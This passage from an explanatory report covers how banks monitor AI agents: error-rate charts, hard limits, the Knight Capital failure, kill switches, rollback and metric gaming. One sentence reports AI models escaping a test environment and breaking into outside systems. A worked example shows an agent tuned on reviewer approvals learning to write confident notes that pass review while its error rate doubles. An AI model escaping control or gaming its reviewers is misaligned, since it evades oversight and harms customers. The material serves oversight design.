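Hospitals face the same problem when they receive sicker patients. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* uses a model in which a patient's predicted risk of death rises from about 2.5% at a surgical risk score of 0 to about 20% at a score of 30. A risk-adjusted CUSUM gives each case its own weights based on its predicted risk. If r is the chance of error that the bank expects for a case, and the chart is looking for a doubling of the odds, the weights are

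- ln(2 ÷ (1 + r)) for an error
- −ln(1 + r) for a correct decision.

An error adds 0.68 to the total on an easy alert and 0.59 on a hard one. A correct decision subtracts 0.01 on an easy alert and 0.10 on a hard one. A surge in hard alerts therefore won't raise the total unless the agent does worse on them than expected.

The adjustment can greatly change how often a chart gives false alarms. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* simulated charts designed to give a false alarm every 400 observations. Without the adjustment, some gave one after about 270 observations and others after about 440. With it, they stayed close to 400.

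The adjustment is only as accurate as the predicted risks. Hubig and colleagues warn that hospitals are often unsure whether their risk models are valid. A bank should base its predictions on features of the case, such as whether the payee is new, and not on the agent's confidence. If a faulty update made the agent both less accurate and less confident, the extra errors would look expected on a chart adjusted for confidence.

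The bank also needs the unadjusted rate. Customers lose the same amount of money whether the agent got worse or the fraudsters got better.

### Model updates and multiple charts

A vendor's update usually has a known date, so the bank can plan for it and might raise its checks from 100 to 400 a day for the first week. The limit then drops to 6.9%, and a doubled error rate would cross it on the first day about four times in five. The extra 300 checks would cost £2,400 a day at £8 each. Restarting the CUSUM at zero on the day of the update keeps evidence about the old version out of the new total, but the bank should keep the old baseline. If it calculated a new one after every update, it would treat each decline in performance as normal.

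AWS recommends showing changes to the model and its configuration on the same dashboard as the rates, so that staff can connect a shift with its cause. This helps only with changes the bank knows about.

Separate charts for each type of case can reveal a problem that an overall rate hides, but each additional chart can also raise false alarms. If a bank runs 50 charts, each with a 0.7% chance of a false alarm per day, at least one will raise a false alarm on 29% of days, and the bank will get about 86 false alarms a year. NCSS's *P Charts*, documentation for statistical software, warns of a similar effect when users apply several tests to one chart.

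To keep the total number of false alarms down, the bank could raise each limit from 10 errors to 13, but as the table showed, this makes each chart much slower to detect a change. The bank would also need 100 checks a day for every type of case. If it instead divided its 100 checks equally among five types, each chart would have 20 checks a day and raise an alarm at four errors. The bank would then take an average of 14 days to notice that one type's error rate had doubled.

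Hubig and colleagues tested charts on simulated hospitals that treated 7, 42 or 105 patients a year for a given condition. At the smallest hospitals, most charts failed to detect a real deterioration within the year. In one case with seven patients, the false-alarm rate was about 15% because a single bad outcome triggered an alarm. A bank that has only a few dozen cases of some type should review each one instead of charting them.

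### Which harms need a hard limit

A bank can estimate how much a change will cost before it triggers an alarm by multiplying the extra errors per day by the average loss per error and the average number of days until the alarm. For the agent that closes alerts, 40 extra errors a day at £50 each for 3.6 days comes to £7,200, which a bank could reasonably accept. If the same agent released payments and each extra error cost £5,000, the loss would be £720,000.

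Averages are little help in monitoring rare, very large losses. Suppose an agent wrongly releases a £2 million payment once in 100,000 decisions. At 1,000 decisions a day, this happens about every 100 days, and a random check of one decision in ten would probably miss it. Even if analysts checked that payment, it would add only one error to the day's count. If such mistakes became twice as common, the error rate would rise by only 0.001 percentage points.

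Weighting the rate by value would reveal this loss, but only after the money had left. Dai and colleagues argue that expected performance is a weak guide when rare failures cause most of the harm. They also distinguish preferences about an output from structural constraints, such as capacity limits, which must hold at every step. A limit of this kind has to be applied before the agent acts.

| Harm | Can a rate catch it in time? | Limit before the action |
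|---|---|---|
| More wrong closures of low-value alerts | Usually, if staff check a daily sample and can reopen cases | None needed beyond the agent's normal permissions |
| False matches in reconciliation | Yes, if checks come before anyone relies on the match | Approval for large differences |
| One very large payment to a fraudster | No | Human approval above a set amount |
| The same payment sent many times | No, because the damage takes minutes | Caps on payments per minute and value per hour; a block on duplicates |
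| A payment to a sanctioned person | No, because one is too many | An automatic check against the sanctions list |
| Customer records sent to an outsider | No, because nobody can recall them | Access only to the records the case requires |

### Knight Capital: a loss too fast for monitoring

The best-documented loss that happened too quickly for people to stop was at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The system that failed in August 2012 was a conventional order router, not an AI agent, but it could act on the market without approval. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, that Knight settled without admitting or denying its findings.

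In late July, Knight installed new code on its router in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old code. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated the old code, which began sending orders to the market. The old code no longer kept a working count of the shares it had bought or sold, so it kept sending orders after it had filled each customer's order.

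From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error in the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

In the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

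Knight had a monitoring tool, and senior staff saw a large position building up in one account soon after the market opened. But the tool raised no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from. They then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those too.

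The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at that point would have prevented nearly all of the loss. The SEC also found that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison would have revealed the fault even if nobody knew its cause.

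An error rate would not have helped, because seven of the eight servers were processing orders correctly. Even a perfect chart with one point per hour would have raised its first alarm after the damage was done.

A bank can set a similar cap for an agent based on the loss it is willing to accept. If staff need 20 minutes to notice a runaway agent and shut it down, and the bank can accept a loss of £100,000, the agent should be able to pay out no more than £300,000 an hour. If its normal payouts exceed that, the bank has to shorten the response time or accept a larger possible loss.

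## Responding to a signal, and what happens when a rate becomes a target

Knight Capital's staff saw a problem within minutes and made it worse because they guessed wrong about the cause. Before an agent sets off an alarm, a bank needs to settle what staff may do about it, who decides, and how the agent gets its authority back.

### Five responses

The table lists the responses from mildest to most severe. It shows one workable way to divide authority, and a bank could choose another.

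| Response | Cause it suits | Who can order it | Main cost | Evidence for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check more cases | Not yet known, or possibly chance | Lead of the review team | Analysts' time | A larger sample shows the usual error rate, or staff have found and fixed the cause |
| Lower the threshold for escalation | Overconfidence, or errors that now cost more | Manager who owns the agent's work | More reviews and longer waits | The agent's confidence matches its results on recent cases, or errors cost less again |
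| Narrow what the agent may do | Errors confined to one kind of case, tool or amount | The same manager, or the duty manager at night | Staff take over that work | The agent passes a trial on those cases alongside staff |
| Return to an earlier version | A change to the model, instructions or tools that the bank can undo | Technology manager on duty | Loss of whatever the new version improved | A corrected version does at least as well as the old one on past and live cases |
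| Suspend the agent | Unauthorised actions, or serious losses that are still growing | Anyone on duty in operations, risk or security | Staff take over everything | Staff have fixed the cause and traced the agent's past actions |

Staff do not have to try these in order. If an agent has paid the same invoice forty times, they should suspend the agent first and investigate afterwards.

It should be easier to restrict an agent than to restore its authority. Analysts should be able to suspend an agent without asking, and nobody should punish them for a false alarm, because suspending a sound agent by mistake only delays some of the bank's work. Restoring authority should need approval from someone who gains nothing from the agent's speed, such as a manager in the independent risk team.

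A bank can lower the threshold for escalation, so that the agent needs more confidence to act alone. This works only if the agent's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Otherwise, the change sends more sound cases to analysts and catches few of the errors.

A bank can narrow an agent's permissions quickly only if its systems allow it. In The Business Times, Pan recalls asking an executive at a global bank whether the bank could change what an agent was allowed to do while the agent was running. The executive replied that the question was hard and needed more study.

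Going back to an earlier version won't help if the problem comes from outside the agent, such as when fraudsters find a new method. It may also be impossible if a supplier has withdrawn the old model. The old version can have faults of its own, as Knight discovered, so the bank should keep it tested and ready to run.

Some American banks have been working on the most severe responses since July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems. Hindustan Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that banks are limiting what their own agents can reach and reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created. Identifying those processes matters because a payment the agent scheduled on Monday could still go out on Tuesday, after the bank had shut the agent down.

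### Staff who can take over

Suspending an agent is realistic only if people can take over its work. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs ten minutes for each. Replacing the agent would take 167 hours a day, or about 24 analysts. If only six are free, they will clear about 250 alerts a day and the queue will grow by about 750. The bank should decide in advance which alerts go first and what happens to the rest, since holding all those payments would delay honest customers and releasing them all would let fraud through.

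According to Hindustan Times, banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. These tests should include people as well as systems, because analysts who have spent a year approving an agent's proposals may be slow at working a case from scratch. A practice day without the agent would show whether they are, at little risk.

### One fault, from alarm to restored authority

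This case and its numbers are invented. An agent closes 1,000 fraud alerts a day without human involvement, 200 of them about payments to new payees. It normally gets 4% wrong, both among those 200 and among the other 800. Analysts check a random 100 closures a day, and ten errors in that sample trigger an alarm. A check costs £8 and a wrong closure costs £50 on average.

On day 1 the bank shortens the agent's instructions. The agent now treats a matching payee name as enough proof that a payment is safe, and its error rate on new-payee alerts jumps to 30%. On day 3 the analysts find 11 errors in their sample.

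| Working day | What the bank does | Result | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Checks 300 more closures from days 1 to 3, half of them about new payees | 45 of 150 wrong for new payees, 6 of 150 for the rest | £2,400 |
| 4 | Sends all new-payee alerts to analysts; tests both sets of instructions on 200 old alerts; goes back to the old instructions | 58 wrong with the new wording, 8 with the old | £1,600 |
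| 4 | Rechecks the other 390 new-payee closures from days 1 to 3 | 180 wrong among all 600 | £3,120 |
| 5–6 | Logs the agent's proposals on new-payee alerts while analysts decide without seeing them | 17 of 400 wrong | £3,200 |
| 7–11 | Lets the agent close half the new-payee alerts and checks half of those | 11 of 250 wrong | £6,000 |
| 12 | Restores full authority | | |

The extra checks on day 3 showed that the fault affected only new payees, so the bank could let the agent continue its other work. Sending 200 alerts a day to analysts costs £1,600, while letting the agent close them at a 30% error rate would cost £3,000. Once the error rate is back to 4%, the agent's errors on those alerts cost only £400 a day, so continuing to send them to analysts would waste money.

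On day 4, before anyone had seen the trial results, the risk team set the condition for lifting the restriction. The upper end of the 95% interval had to be below 8%, twice the normal rate. The first trial gave an interval of 2.7% to 6.7% and the second 2.5% to 7.7%, so both passed. If the team had set the condition after seeing the results, managers who were short of analysts could have argued for whatever standard the agent had met.

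Fixing the instructions didn't help customers whose alerts the agent had already closed, so analysts reviewed those closures. They used the log, which recorded the version that handled each case, to find all 600 new-payee closures since the edit. They started with the latest and largest payments, where the bank was most likely to recover the money. Of the 180 wrong closures, 30 had let a fraud through, and the bank contacted those customers. It also marked all 180 in the log so that nobody would later use them as examples of correct decisions.

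The bank did not recheck the roughly 2,000 other closures from those days. Rechecking them would have cost about £16,000 and found some 80 errors worth £4,000, and there was no sign that the edit had affected them. If they had been sanctions alerts, the bank should have rechecked them all, because a single missed match can be unlawful.

The reviews cost about £16,300, as much as the fault would have cost in a little over six more days. Undoing the edit on day 3 and changing nothing else would have saved most of this, but the bank did not yet know that the edit was the cause. A wrong guess would have meant another 60 wrong closures a day.

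### The cost of review

Review is expensive even when nothing has gone wrong. The figure Pan cited for overseeing a bank's customer-service agent, 70% to 75% of variable running costs, comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which attributes another 20% to 25% to model usage fees. Oversight is a smaller share of total costs, which also include fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey, which advises companies on such projects, gives no method for the estimate.

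If the figures are roughly right, halving the cost of review would cut variable costs by about 36%, while halving model fees would cut them by about 11%, so a manager who needs savings will look at review first. Many managers need savings. McKinsey Quarterly's *Is that AI agent worth it?* reports that 93% of survey respondents had exceeded their AI budgets.

McKinsey recommends redesigning work so that fewer exceptions arise and reviews are simpler. For customer onboarding at a bank, it still expects risk and other experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs. Redesign is good advice when better data or clearer rules remove the doubtful cases. But a manager can also reduce escalations just by making the agent ask for help less often.

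### Three ways a target spoils a rate

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to move it.

Suppose the bank with 10,000 fraud alerts a month offers a manager a bonus for cutting escalations from 8% to 5%. The agent had been escalating 800 alerts, of which 480 needed a person. If it drops 300 escalations at random, about 180 alerts that needed a person will no longer reach one. The bank saves £2,400 on reviews but loses £9,000 at £50 an error. Escalation precision stays at 60% and the override rate on escalations at 30%, but recall falls from 57% to 35%. The manager's budget shows the saving that month, while the losses may appear months later in another department's budget.

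Targets for reviewers can do similar damage. Suppose an analyst needs 3 minutes to approve a proposal and 15 to override one, because an override means calling the customer and writing down reasons. If 20% of proposals are wrong and she corrects them all, she finishes about 78 cases in a seven-hour day. If her target is 100 cases, she has time to override only 10% of them, so she has to approve half the errors to meet it, even if she never gets tired.

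A bank may also tune its agent by rewarding proposals that reviewers approve, which teaches the agent to produce what reviewers accept. Suppose the agent can work in two ways. In the first, it looks for conflicting evidence and reports it. It is wrong on 10% of cases, and reviewers, who can see this evidence, override 15%. In the second, it stops at the first plausible explanation and writes a confident note. It is wrong on 20% of cases, but reviewers override only 8%. Tuning on approvals favours the second way, so the override rate nearly halves while the error rate doubles. Tuning on later outcomes and blind second reviews would reduce this risk, but they take longer to collect.

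Customer-service teams often track a *containment rate*, the share of conversations that an agent finishes without a person. McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* notes that a bot could contain 90% of disputes and still raise the cost per contact if customers call back three days later with the same problem. It also describes a bank that expected calls about car-loan payments to be easy to automate, then found that AI could safely handle only 20% of them. A high containment target would have pushed the bank to let the bot handle the other 80% too. EvaluAgent's *AI Agent monitoring* adds that a customer who asks for a person, isn't transferred and gives up still counts as contained. EvaluAgent sells monitoring software, so it benefits from pointing out such flaws, but this one follows from how the rate is defined.

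### Klarna's customer service

EvaluAgent calls Klarna, a Swedish payments company, the clearest illustration of the containment problem. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* states that its subsidiary Klarna Bank is an authorised bank under Swedish supervision, but the case concerns customer service, and the evidence for a containment problem is mixed.

Klarna launched an AI assistant in February 2024. According to OpenAI, which supplied the model, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's service chats, and customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that Klarna would need about 700 fewer agents, all employed by outside suppliers.

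In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). The rehiring that followed started with two freelance agents, and a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped the new remote workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna still outsourced, rather than the AI assistant.

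In September he told Reuters that Klarna had "over indexed" on cutting costs with AI and was correcting course. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reported just over two dozen open positions. By November he was crediting the assistant with the work of more than 850 people and savings of $60 million, and said he did not think hiring was the right approach for now, according to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025).

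Siemiatkowski's account contradicts EvaluAgent's claim that nobody had been watching the quality of the conversations. He told CBS News that the key measure was whether the assistant made fewer mistakes than people on average, that Klarna monitored this closely, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. He gave no error rate, so outsiders can't check his account. There is also little sign that the assistant was slow to hand customers over to staff. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to human support.

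Klarna's published measures did not show the lower quality that Siemiatkowski described. The month he admitted this, the company reported steady customer satisfaction and a 40% fall in service costs per transaction over two years, according to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive. The mix of requests may explain part of the difference. Julie Geller of Info-Tech Research Group told the publication that the assistant was handling the simple, high-volume requests. If human agents got the harder ones, equal satisfaction scores would not mean that the assistant's work was as good as theirs.

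The savings are also hard to attribute to the assistant. Fintech Takes notes that Klarna's service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. In the filing for its share sale, Klarna credited the assistant with $39 million of savings in 2024, according to The Information, but costs had already fallen by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant launched.

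The case is therefore good evidence that a company can give cost too much weight while its published service measures look healthy. But it does not show that a target for containment or escalation caused the decline, and Klarna did not say how large the decline was.

### Protecting the rates from pressure

One remedy is to pair each rate with another that gets worse if someone games the first. A bank can report the escalation rate beside the error rate of autonomous decisions, and reviewers' speed beside the share of seeded errors they catch.

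The second measure must be precise enough to reveal the harm. When the manager cut escalations from 8% to 5%, the error rate of closed alerts rose from 4% to about 5.8%. With 500 checks a month, analysts would expect about 20 errors before the cut and 29 after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The bank would need a larger sample or several months of results to detect the rise, and it might pay the bonus before then.

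A single figure for total cost avoids some of this trouble because it includes the cost of both reviews and errors. McKinsey recommends judging an agent by the full cost of completing a job, including the people involved. A bank should add the estimated cost of errors. Total cost rose from £24,800 before the cut, with 800 reviews and 368 wrong closures, to £31,400 afterwards, with 500 reviews and 548 wrong closures. This figure is only as good as the estimated cost of an error, so a manager who is judged on it should not set that estimate.

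Giving the checks to a separate team removes the most obvious conflict of interest. That team should draw the random samples, keep the seeded cases secret and decide what counts as an error. It will know less about the daily work than the people it checks, and it may report too many errors if it is judged on finding them. It also needs a budget that operations can't cut. U.S. Bank ended its below-the-line tests when they repeatedly revealed suspicious activity.

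Banks should not tie a bonus to any single rate, but dropping the bonus removes only part of the pressure, because a manager with too few analysts still has to clear the queue. Paying reviewers for accuracy is better in principle than paying for speed, but few banks could measure each reviewer's accuracy well enough. If an analyst catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, her true rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%. That estimate can help a bank decide what training she needs, but it is too uncertain to set her pay.
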